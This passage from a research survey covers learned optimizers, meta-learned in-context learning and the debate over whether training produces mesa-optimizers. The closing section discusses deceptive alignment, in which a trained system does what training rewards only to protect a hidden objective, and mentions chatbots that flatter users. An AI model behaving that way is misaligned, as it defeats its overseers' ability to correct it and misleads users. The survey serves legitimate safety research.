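Lion's limited use is about what one would expect of a rule that roughly equals AdamW in careful tests. It is weak evidence about automated search in general, because most optimizers that people design don't displace AdamW either. The independent benchmarks are better evidence. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people had designed every optimizer that clearly beat AdamW, and the only one found by automated search matched it or did slightly worse.

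## Analysis of the discovered rules: what they do and what they optimize

Benchmarks measure how well a discovered rule works but don't show how it works. Lion's formula is only three lines long, so researchers can read it directly. A learned optimizer's rule is spread over the weights of a neural network, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what it does.

### Familiar techniques inside a trained network

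Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained four recurrent networks as optimizers and analyzed how they worked. Each was trained for a different task: solving random linear regressions, minimizing a two-variable test function, or training one of two small neural networks. The optimizers received only the gradient as input. All four achieved a lower average loss over a run, the measure used in meta-training, than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the researchers had chosen the settings of those rules from 2,500 candidates per task.

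To see what an optimizer does at a given moment, researchers froze its memory, fed in a range of gradients and plotted how far a weight would move for each. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, clipping flattens its ends, and adaptive methods such as RMSProp change its steepness.

They identified momentum by looking for fixed points, which are memory states that stay the same as long as the gradient is zero. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly, so its memory splits into independent directions that each follow

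v ← β·v + α·g + a constant

This is the momentum formula, with a separate β and α for each direction. On three of the tasks, one or two directions seemed to account for most of the optimizer's behavior, and moving the memory along them shifted the plotted line as momentum does. In some cases β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value, and the learned optimizer then performed only as well as ordinary momentum.

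Clipping was visible in the plots, which flattened for large gradients. The optimizer for the two-variable function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², relied on clipping more than the one for linear regression. The function's slope in the x direction is −2 at (0, 0) but about −4,000 at (−2, −1), a corner of the region where runs began, so a learning rate that suits one point would work badly at the other.

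Two of the optimizers also contained a learning-rate schedule. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed in only zeros, the memory drifted from its starting state to a fixed point, and the slope of the line relating gradient to update changed along the way. VeLO receives the fraction of training completed as an input, whereas these optimizers tracked training progress in their own memory.

The researchers found adaptive step sizes by holding the gradient at different nonzero values. Each value had its own fixed point, and together these points formed an S-shaped curve. A series of large gradients pulls the memory towards one end of the curve, where steps are smaller relative to the gradient. RMSProp achieves a similar effect by dividing by a running average of squared gradients. The researchers count the learned mechanism as a new way to implement a known idea.

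On MNIST, the optimizer also used different learning rates for different layers, and lower ones for biases (the constants added to each neuron's weighted sum) than for weights. The biases had larger gradients on average, which may be how the optimizer distinguished them from weights, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation.

VeLO's designers gave it running averages of the gradient, but these four networks received only the current gradient, so the momentum in them is stronger evidence of rediscovery. Still, the evidence covers only the best optimizer on each of four small tasks, and the researchers say they lack a full picture of how the mechanisms work together.

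Like Lion, learned optimizers can also change quantities that gradient descent keeps constant. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the first class is correct. The gradients for the three output biases are −0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. They add up to zero because raising all three biases equally would not change any probability. Gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of the biases constant. On its first step without weight decay, Lion changes them by +α, −α and −α, so the sum falls by α.

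*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) found that departures of this kind were much larger in learned optimizers than in Adam or gradient descent. Large departures almost always accompanied the rapid fall in loss at the start of training. Penalizing them during meta-training severely damaged performance, which suggests they are useful. However, the penalty grew with update size, so it may have done harm partly by discouraging large steps.

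### Turning a network back into a formula

If a learned optimizer mostly combines known techniques, a short formula might reproduce it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, recorded the inputs and outputs of a trained LSTM optimizer and then used genetic programming to evolve a formula that fits them. One result, for an optimizer meta-trained on small MNIST classifiers, was

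Δw = 0.013 · e^(−0.835·asinh(t)) · (erfc(sinh(g_t) + Σᵢ cᵢ·tanh(g_{t−i})) − 1)

Here t is the step number and the sum runs over the last 20 gradients, with a fitted constant cᵢ for each. The sum works like momentum. The function erfc(z) − 1 is S-shaped and lies between 1 and −1, so it limits large updates as clipping does. The factor in front is a decaying schedule, 40 times smaller at step 100 than at step 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found these three techniques, among others, by a different method.

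Zheng and colleagues checked the procedure on optimizers with known formulas. It recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a factor of 0.6, it gave weights of 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12 to the five latest gradients, where the true values are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.13. The formula it recovered for Adam accounted for only 89% of the variation in the updates and contained spurious asinh terms. A formula extracted from an unknown network may therefore also contain spurious terms.

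Replacing the network with its formula usually raised the final loss only slightly. On an MNIST classifier somewhat deeper than the one used in meta-training, four of the optimizers had final losses of 0.08 to 0.12, and their formulas' losses were only 0.01 or 0.02 higher. For a fifth, the loss rose from 0.19 to 0.33. Zheng and colleagues then retuned the constants of the best formula on ResNet-50, which was too large to use for meta-training the original LSTM. The retuned formula reached 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.31% for the best momentum setting in their table. That optimizer's inputs already included Adam's ratio m/√v, so any resemblance to Adam was partly due to the designers' choice of inputs.

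A formula simple enough to understand may leave out something important. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, the formula with the closest fit consistently trained better agents than one chosen for both fit and simplicity.

### The problem that Lion solves

Knowing how a rule works doesn't settle what it optimizes. Lion receives the gradient of a loss L, so one might expect it to minimize L. Chen, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that discovered Lion, proved that with weight decay λ it solves another problem:

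minimize L(w), subject to |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight wᵢ

An example with one weight shows why. Let the loss be (w − 3)²/2, which is lowest at w = 3. Below 3, the gradient is negative, so once Lion's running average has the same sign, each step is

w ← w + α·(1 − λ·w)

Lion's sign term pushes w up with a magnitude of 1, and the decay term λ·w pulls it down. With λ = 1, the two cancel at w = 1, so w stops there with a loss of 2, although a loss of zero is possible. With λ = 0.1, they would not cancel until w = 10, so w first reaches 3, where the gradient changes sign, and settles there as the learning rate falls.

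Gradient descent with the same decay behaves differently, because its push weakens as the slope flattens. It stops where (3 − w) = λ·w.

| Where the weight comes to rest | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | 1.5 | 2.73 |
| Lion, with the loss multiplied by 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient descent, with the loss multiplied by 100 | 2.97 | 3.00 |

In gradient descent, weight decay acts as a penalty that a steep enough loss can outweigh. Lion's sign term never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however steep the loss is, so weight decay sets a hard limit on the size of each weight.

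The proof has two stages. Outside the bounds, the decay is stronger than the sign term, so the weight moves inward whatever the gradient is. In the example with λ = 1 and α = 0.01, a weight that starts at 2 halves its distance from the bound about every 69 steps, even though the loss rises as it does so. Inside the bounds, the loss itself can go up and down, but Chen, Liu and colleagues found a combined quantity that falls steadily:

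L(w) + k · Σᵢ (|mᵢ| + λ·wᵢ·mᵢ)

Here m is Lion's stored average and k is a positive constant. The added terms can't be negative while every weight is within its bound. The steady fall holds exactly in the limit of very small steps, and ordinary steps introduce an error that shrinks as the learning rate decreases.

In an experiment with λ = 10, all the weights of an image classifier were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps. In another, the final training loss rose only when λ exceeded about 0.56, as expected if smaller values leave a good solution within the bounds.

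The theorem assumes exact gradients, but real training uses noisy estimates from batches. Suppose the gradient in the example has noise with a standard deviation of 12, four times the slope at w = 0. The sign is then sometimes wrong, which weakens the average push toward the minimum. With Lion's default factors and a small learning rate, the weight settles around 0.87 instead of 1 when λ = 1, and around 2.5 instead of 3 when λ = 0.1. With noise, decay can therefore shift the result even when the true minimum is well within the bounds.

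### The same bound in rules that people designed

In the slides *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer*, Qiang Liu, who worked on the proof, recalls that the group at first did not believe Lion was a correct algorithm and tried hard to find more principled variants. They were surprised that a program search had produced a rule with so much mathematical structure.

Much of that structure was already in the starting program. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a similar result for AdamW. If AdamW converges when every step uses the full dataset, it stops at a point where, to first order, no small move within the region |wᵢ| ≤ 1/λ would lower the loss. The proof requires β₁, the averaging factor for the gradient, to be no larger than β₂, the factor for its square. It also requires a learning rate that never increases but doesn't shrink too quickly.

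In the example with λ = 1, AdamW also stops at 1. Near that point the gradient stays close to −2, so its running average is −2 and the square root of its average square is 2. Their ratio is −1, which cancels the decay just as Lion's sign term does. AdamW therefore already has the bound. Evolution kept the weight decay but changed the division so that every step has the same size, which made the bound stricter.

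AdamW's bound is less dependable than Lion's. Xie and Li trained a small language model with λ set to 1 and 2. When β₁ and β₂ were equal, or were 0.9 and 0.95, the largest weight ended within 1/λ. With the common default of 0.9 and 0.999, it ended above 1/λ, because AdamW's steps can temporarily exceed the normal limit. They also expect weights to rarely reach the bound when gradients are very noisy.

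*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proved a comparable constraint for Muon, another hand-designed rule. With weight decay, Muon limits the factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch any input, again to 1/λ. Any rule that combines steps of limited size with this kind of decay therefore solves a different problem from minimizing the loss that people supply, whether it was evolved or designed by hand.

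Understanding the gap also lets people remove it. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies decay to a weight only when the optimizer's step already pulls that weight towards zero. In the example with λ = 1, this turns the decay off while Lion is pushing w up, so w passes 1 and reaches 3. On language models with 338 million to 2 billion weights, the change generally lowered the final validation loss for AdamW, Lion and Muon.

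Among solutions with equal loss, this modified decay still favours those with small weights. The 2020 learned optimizer did too, although nobody had programmed it to.

### An implicit bias and an internal objective

Xie and Li call AdamW's bound an implicit bias, meaning it comes from how the rule updates the weights, not from a term in the loss. Unlike a mesa-objective, such a bias isn't represented inside the system that has it. Lion's program never calculates 1/λ, checks whether a weight is within that limit, or compares one possible weight with another. The loss affects the program through the gradient, which is computed outside it, and mathematicians derived the bound later.

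A theorem that a rule minimizes some function is not evidence that the rule represents that function, because one can often find some quantity that a system steadily lowers. Liu introduces the proof with ordinary momentum, which in the limit of small steps lowers the sum of the loss and a kinetic energy, like a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball comes to rest at a low point without having any representation of it.

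Changing part of a system can help distinguish what it does from what it optimizes. Deleting Lion's decay term removes the bound on the weights, and nothing else in the program compensates. A system that searched for ways to keep its weights small could respond by finding another way.

An implicit bias can still matter for safety, since it can make a trained model differ from the one the loss alone would select. But it doesn't involve planning, and people can find and remove it when the rule is a short formula.

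The mechanisms that Maheswaranathan and colleagues identified also respond to past gradients, and none requires comparing options. Each weight in their experiments had its own memory and received only its own gradient, which left little room for a search across many weights. This argument is weaker for VeLO, whose LSTMs exchange information about different parts of the model, and for DiscoRL, whose agents learn predictions about future rewards that a search could use.

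## Experiments in which the network must develop its own way of learning

The learned optimizers and reinforcement learning rules described so far all changed the weights of another network. In most of the experiments below, a single network with frozen weights must learn each new task through its internal activity.

In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues showed that a network can develop its own way of learning, according to *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trained a recurrent network by backpropagation on a series of related functions. At each step, the network received a new input and the correct answer for the previous one. Every episode used a different function, so the network needed those answers to identify the function. After training, it could improve within new episodes even with its weights fixed.

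### Learning from reward with frozen weights

In 2016, RL² and *Learning to reinforcement learn* extended the method to reinforcement learning by giving the network its previous action and reward in place of the previous answer.

One experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn* uses a slot machine with eleven arms and episodes of five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payment of 0.7 means arm 7 is the target. The target changes at random between episodes.

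When arm 7 is the target, the trained network pulls arm 11, receives 0.7, and then pulls arm 7 four times, for a total of 20.7. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the ordinary arms one by one and staying with the target once it is found. The first pull yields less than a random ordinary arm would, with an average reward of 0.55 instead of 1.4. Two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, did not use the information in arm 11's reward.

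The outer loop learned most of the solution here. The weights contain everything that stays the same across episodes, including which arm is informative and how to interpret its reward. Within an episode, the network's activity only has to record which of ten arms is the target, which a table with ten entries could do equally well.

A second experiment gives better evidence of a learning rule. The payoff probabilities of two arms changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, and the network could tell which kind it was in only from its rewards. The researchers fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices and found that the learning rate was higher when the probabilities changed quickly, an adjustment nobody had programmed.

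The learned procedures suited their training tasks. Networks trained on pairs of arms whose payoff probabilities summed to 1 did well on such pairs, but on independent arms they did worse than networks trained on independent arms. When the researchers removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance.

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for slot machines with independent arms if play continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less. With ten arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned 83.5 and their approximation of the Gittins index earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 439, the approximation earned 464, and random choices earned 250. To find out why RL² fell short, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins method. It performed as well as the original, so the network could implement a better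 learning method than reinforcement learning had found.

The outer loop's success varied with the random start. In another task from *Learning to reinforcement learn*, the network saw two unfamiliar images, one of which earned a reward throughout the episode. No fixed preference could do well. With the best settings, 43% of random starts reached top performance in a design with two recurrent layers, and 26% did so with one. Some of the other runs may still have learned, but less well, so the best runs are a poor guide to reliability.

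### Bayesian behavior and internal states

According to the Bayesian argument, training of this kind should produce a network that uses its experience optimally. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks for which they could calculate the optimal behavior. They trained ten recurrent networks per task, using episodes of 20 steps. The networks' results were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

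They also examined whether the networks worked the same way as the Bayesian solution. For each task, they trained a separate network to translate the internal states of one system into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states produced the right outputs. Translating the trained network's states into Bayesian states worked well, but the reverse translation often gave inaccurate outputs.

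This is probably because training doesn't force a network to use the fewest possible states. A trained network may have different states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the Bayesian predictor has one state for both, and no translation can turn one state into two.

On the slot-machine tasks, the states of even untrained networks were easy to match with Bayesian ones. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random network tends to give every history its own state, from which a translator can recover almost anything. A match between states is therefore weak evidence of a learned algorithm unless the outputs match too.

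The optimal behavior also depends on what the outer loop rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified meta-training to produce agents that were sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge, unlike Bayes-optimal agents.

### From memorizing tasks to learning new ones

Most of these experiments drew tasks from an unlimited supply. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) limited the number of tasks to find out when a network would memorize them. They made each task from the MNIST digits by multiplying every image by a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. A transformer read a sequence of these images with their labels and had to classify each image before seeing its label.

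When trained on few tasks, the transformer was accurate from the first image and did not improve during the sequence, because it had memorized the tasks and could recognize each one from a single image. With more tasks, its accuracy rose during the sequence, but only on tasks from training, because the examples helped it identify a task it had stored. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, it also improved on new tasks, including scrambled clothing images from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. Improvement during a sequence is therefore not enough to show that a network can learn a new task.

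The table gives accuracy on new tasks after 99 examples. All the methods except gradient descent had been meta-trained on scrambled MNIST digits.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one example at a time | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% |
| VSML, with parts of its structure built in | 79.0% | 68.5% | 24.1% |

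A random guess would be right 10% of the time, so even the better learners learned little from 99 CIFAR-10 photographs. The LSTM's poor results fit the finding that, across several types of network, the amount of memory available during a sequence predicted learning ability better than the number of weights. A transformer has a large memory because it keeps information about every item in the sequence.

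The training runs also show that memorization can be a small step towards a learner, as well as an alternative to one. In one run, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Larger batches shortened this plateau and more tasks lengthened it, so a network given too many tasks could still be stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed order of labels for part of every batch. The network memorized this easy part first and then went on to general learning.

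### A threshold in linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a problem in which both the memorizing solution and the general one have exact formulas. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. In each example, the answer y is the sum of eight inputs weighted by w, plus noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts each answer before seeing it. Training uses a fixed set of M tasks but always generates new examples.

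The best predictor for the M training tasks keeps a list of them. It gives each a weight according to how well it fits the examples so far, then averages. The best predictor for all possible tasks is ridge regression, which calculates w from the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. With a single coefficient and the noise level of this experiment, it is

ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25)

Suppose the training tasks were w = −1 and w = 1, and the new task has w = 3. After one example with x = 1 and y = 3, the predictor with the list estimates w as 1, the closest entry in its list, while ridge regression gives 3/1.25 = 2.4. After four such examples, ridge regression gives 2.82, and the list predictor's estimate is still 1.

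With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of the predictor with the list, and it did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its behavior moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformer more examples of the same tasks. This made it more like the predictor with the list when the number of tasks was below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression when the number was above it.

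The Bayesian argument does not predict the result above the threshold. The predictor with the list is optimal for the training tasks however many there are, so a network trained to the minimum of its loss should match it. The transformer instead stopped short of the minimum and did better on new tasks as a result. Selection by training score alone therefore cannot explain why training produced the general learner. Some bias in the training process, perhaps towards simpler solutions, must have favoured it.

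Other results fit this explanation. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made performance worse. A smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Similarly, the animals in Dridi and Lehmann's model benefit from learning once the stimuli outnumber what they can store. The threshold also rose with the size of the problem, from about 16,000 tasks with eight coefficients to about 65,000 with 32, which is modest compared with the exponential growth in the number of tasks needed to cover all possibilities.

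Kinds of task diversity other than the number of tasks also matter. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used a different measure of diversity and also found a transition. As diversity increased, transformers went from learning in context only on tasks from their training distribution to generalizing to the entire space of tasks.

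### Learners that fade

A network that develops its own way of learning may later lose it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Before each character, the transformer saw eight labeled examples, three of them from the same class as the character it had to label. It could copy the label from a matching example. It could also memorize every class's label, because the labels never changed during training.

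One test reassigned labels at random to determine which method the network used, since only a network that reads the examples can handle this change. Accuracy on the test rose and then fell as memorization gradually took over, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study of the same setup missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

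Making the transformer deeper had no consistent effect. The decline was slower with more classes, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Weight decay acted in the same direction in the regression experiments.

The budget model suggests that the network would memorize here, since a fixed solution was available for every class, but it does not explain why in-context learning came first. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the two strategies help each other develop as well as compete. When the example in the context matched the character to be labeled, in-context learning persisted instead of eventually giving way to memorization.

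*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that whether transformers memorized or generalized depended on task diversity. Those trained on few tasks memorized them immediately. Those trained on a moderate number generalized first and memorized later, and those trained on many often kept generalizing throughout training.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates the number of tasks above which a network never memorizes them. As the number of tasks K approached about 7,000, the time until memorization grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula, a network would take about 12 times as long to memorize 6,000 tasks as 3,500. Above 7,000, the network should keep the general solution permanently. This is a hypothesis, because no finite experiment can rule out later memorization, but a separate measure of how well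 networks had memorized individual tasks gave a consistent estimate. The figure of 7,000 applies only to that setup.

### Evolution with a supplied learning rule

*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021) falls between these experiments and those with a reserved learning step. Its network of 70 neurons can change its own connections during its lifetime, but by a rule that Miconi chose. The rule occasionally nudges a neuron's activity at random. If a reward follows, the rule strengthens the connections that were active in the direction of the nudge. Evolution sets the initial weights and how changeable each connection is.

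There are three loops. In each trial, the network sees two stimuli, each 0 or 1, holds them in its activity and gives a response of 0 or 1. Over a lifetime of 400 trials, the rule changes the network's connections to suit one task. Across 1,000 generations, evolution improves the performance that networks reach by the end of their lifetimes.

There are 16 possible tasks of this kind. Miconi withheld the task of judging whether the two stimuli are the same, along with its opposite, and evolved networks on the other 14. Before evolution, the rule produced little learning in a random network. After evolution, the networks could learn the withheld task from reward.

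When Miconi switched off changes to the connections, evolution failed even on the training tasks. The network still received error signals and could in principle have learned through its activity alone, as RL² does, but a network this small did not. Fourteen tasks were enough for a network given a learning rule, whereas Kirsch and colleagues' transformers needed thousands. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast fits Kirsch and colleagues' view that built-in structure greatly reduces the number of tasks a search needs.

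### One layer of attention as one step of gradient descent

None of these results identifies the update rule inside a network. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) identified such a rule in small transformers. They worked out which weights would implement gradient descent, then checked whether training produced them.

The attention layers of a transformer pass information between the items in a sequence. Each item j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and the item that needs information produces a query q. In linear attention, a simplified version, the layer adds this to the item:

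Σⱼ vⱼ · (kⱼ · q)

The product kⱼ · q measures how well the key and query match. Standard attention also applies softmax, which converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the sequence contains N examples, each with an input xⱼ and an answer yⱼ, followed by a new input x_q whose answer is missing. Gradient descent could fit a linear model W·x to the examples by reducing half the average squared error. Starting from W = 0, one step with learning rate η gives

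W = (η/N) · Σⱼ yⱼxⱼᵀ

so the prediction for the new input is

W·x_q = (η/N) · Σⱼ yⱼ · (xⱼ · x_q)

This is the attention formula with kⱼ = xⱼ, q = x_q and vⱼ = (η/N)·yⱼ. The layer's weights only have to copy the inputs into the keys and the query, and the scaled answers into the values. The layer then outputs the prediction of a model trained for one step, without computing W explicitly.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.2, gradient descent moves W from 0 to 1 and predicts 3. The attention layer multiplies each example's input by the new input, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then multiplies these products by the examples' answers and adds the results, which gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying 30 by 0.2/2 also gives 3.

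More layers can take more steps of gradient descent if each layer also subtracts its predictions from the answers in the examples. Here, that leaves errors of 1 and 2. The next layer adds (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) × 0.1 = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A second gradient descent step gives the same result by moving W to 1.5. Further layers would approach the correct answer, 6.

### What training finds

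Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples, using new problems at every training step. The trained layer made the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. Its weights matched those the researchers had derived, apart from scale, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

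This is unusually direct evidence, but the design allowed few other solutions. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) cites three proofs, including one in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), that one gradient step is the best in-context learner a single layer of this type can be for linear regression. The experiment therefore shows that training finds the best solution available to the layer, but not that it would still produce gradient descent if there were other good options.

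Trained models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. They closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step to make the loss more evenly steep in all directions. Models with standard softmax attention matched the theory less closely.

These transformers were trained on regression problems with the examples already laid out for them. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each sequence has its own unknown matrix, which determines each item from the one before.

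The first layer learned to copy each item's predecessor alongside it, which turns the sequence into pairs of inputs and answers. The later layers seemed to fit a linear model to these pairs step by step. As the sequence got longer, the error of three- and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of an algorithm that the researchers had derived and tuned for its own performance, not to imitate the transformers. The evidence for these standard transformers is less direct than a match between weights, because it comes from errors and from information that the researchers could read out of the layers.

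The transformer also improved with more examples on a task it had not trained on, a series of separate regression examples. But it still built its training data in the way that suited the original sequences, treating every item as the answer to the one before. So besides pairing each input with its answer, it paired each answer with the next, unrelated input.

Von Oswald and colleagues call the mechanism a mesa-optimizer because it arose through training.

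### Whether language models learn this way

The 2022 study suggested that large language models might use similar mechanisms when they learn from examples in their input. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) questions whether the idea applies to models pretrained on ordinary data.

There are good reasons for doubt. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves say that training a transformer directly on regression problems forces it to learn in context, whereas in language models the ability emerges without being trained for directly. Their later experiments removed this difference but still used artificial sequences of numbers. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that proving some set of weights implements gradient descent doesn't show that training will find those weights.

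Reordering the examples is a partial test. The sum in the one-layer derivation is the same in any order. If a model's answers change when its examples are reordered, the model must be doing something other than, or in addition to, this kind of step. It could still be using a version of gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time.

The model could instead be inferring which of many familiar tasks it faces, as in the Bayesian account, or relying on induction heads, which are attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still presents these accounts alongside gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) calls both the gradient-descent and Bayesian views useful but builds on the gradient-descent view.

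A transformer's behavior alone may not distinguish the two accounts. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the possible coefficients follow a bell curve, and the algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues derived for deep transformers approaches the same answer as layers are added. A transformer that matches ridge regression therefore supports both accounts.

*When Context Sticks* reports that Yin and Steinhardt compared several language models and found that the larger ones learn from a few examples mainly through another mechanism, function-vector heads. These are parts of the attention layers that carry a compact representation of the task, and they may develop from induction heads during training. If they mostly select a task that the model already knows, much of this learning is closer to the task identification that Kirsch and colleagues saw at moderate diversity than to fitting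 a new model by gradient descent.

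## What these results show about mesa-optimization: the dispute

Outer loops have produced inner learners in evolved programs, recurrent networks and small transformers. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this makes mesa-optimization likely. Much of the argument concerns the comparison with biological evolution, especially which part of AI development corresponds to evolution and which to a single animal's learning.

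### Goals that nobody chose

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution mainly to explain their terms, and base their argument on the tasks and the training process. Besides diversity and compression, they point to chess and Go, where the best programs of the time looked ahead through possible moves using search that people had written into them. A network that learned to play chess well without this built-in search would plausibly have to develop something like a tree search. They also suggest that a system trained to predict people might come to optimize, because people plan and the system could reuse its model of planning.

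A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective in training but not elsewhere, like the agent that seeks red things instead of doors. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger distinguished this inner alignment problem from the outer alignment problem of choosing a loss that captures what people want. Hubinger and colleagues consider deceptive alignment, in which a system does what training rewards only to protect a different objective, one of the most dangerous forms of pseudo-alignment. Such a system would need an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights. It would also have to understand that training selects it by some criterion, and expect that selection to end. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers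 were very poorly understood.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rely more heavily on evolution. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, probably without knowing that the nuts will feed them in winter. Natural selection could produce that urge more easily than a squirrel that plans its year around passing on its genes. They argue that gradient descent also strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, which may be why chatbots flatter their users. Developers are therefore in the position of natural selection rather than of an engineer, because they choose the score but not the mechanism.

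The squirrel's urge requires neither learning nor search, so this version of the worry could be correct even if training never produced an inner learner. Experiments on outer loops therefore test only part of the worry. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The objection has less force against the narrower claim that selection tends to produce inner learners, because many experiments have tested that claim.

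*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* also compares evolution with gradient descent. A human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, a much narrower bottleneck than the weights of a large network. If such a bottleneck favors inner search, as Hubinger and colleagues expect, gradient descent should produce mesa-optimizers less readily than evolution did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that gradient descent, with less pressure towards simplicity, can reach many more solutions, so they expect the resulting systems to resemble people even less. The two conclusions are compatible, because one is about whether an inner optimizer appears and the other is about what a trained system ends up pursuing.

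### Byrnes: people will write the learning algorithm

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) disputes one forecast of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. In that forecast, an automated search designs the learning algorithm, and people who inspect the result don't understand how it learns. Byrnes expects people to write the algorithm and use search only to tune it. On this view, the genome corresponds to the engineers' code, a lifetime of learning to training, and evolution to the engineers.

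The main argument is about running time. Automated search works well for things that are complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but take a long time to run. If an early AGI needed weeks or months to learn about the world from scratch, an outer loop would get very little information from each candidate. Byrnes expects dozens of bits in total, which is enough to adjust some settings but not to invent a new kind of learner.

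A rough calculation suggests this limit could be tight. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates supplies about ten bits of selection. If each candidate takes three months, a project that runs 1,000 in parallel can complete four rounds a year, which supplies about 40 bits. In AutoML-Zero's narrowed search space, about one random program in 10¹² could learn to fit a weighted sum plus a constant, so finding one also takes about 40 bits. The year's 4,000 very expensive runs would therefore supply about as much selection as it took to find a program that learns a linear model, with the right operations already provided.

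Outer loops that use gradients can learn more from each run, because a run gives them a slope for every weight in the update rule instead of a single score. DiscoRL's designers trained a rule this way that nobody can read as a formula, and it beat hand-designed rules on Atari games. In 2021 Byrnes wrote that, as far as he knew, meta-learning had not produced state-of-the-art results by designing a learner from scratch. DiscoRL weakens that point, though its agents still learned by ordinary gradient descent and had a conventional value estimate. Gradients also become unreliable over long runs, which is why VeLO's designers avoided them. The argument that outer-loop search takes too much compute therefore remains strongest for slow inner learners, the kind Byrnes had in mind.

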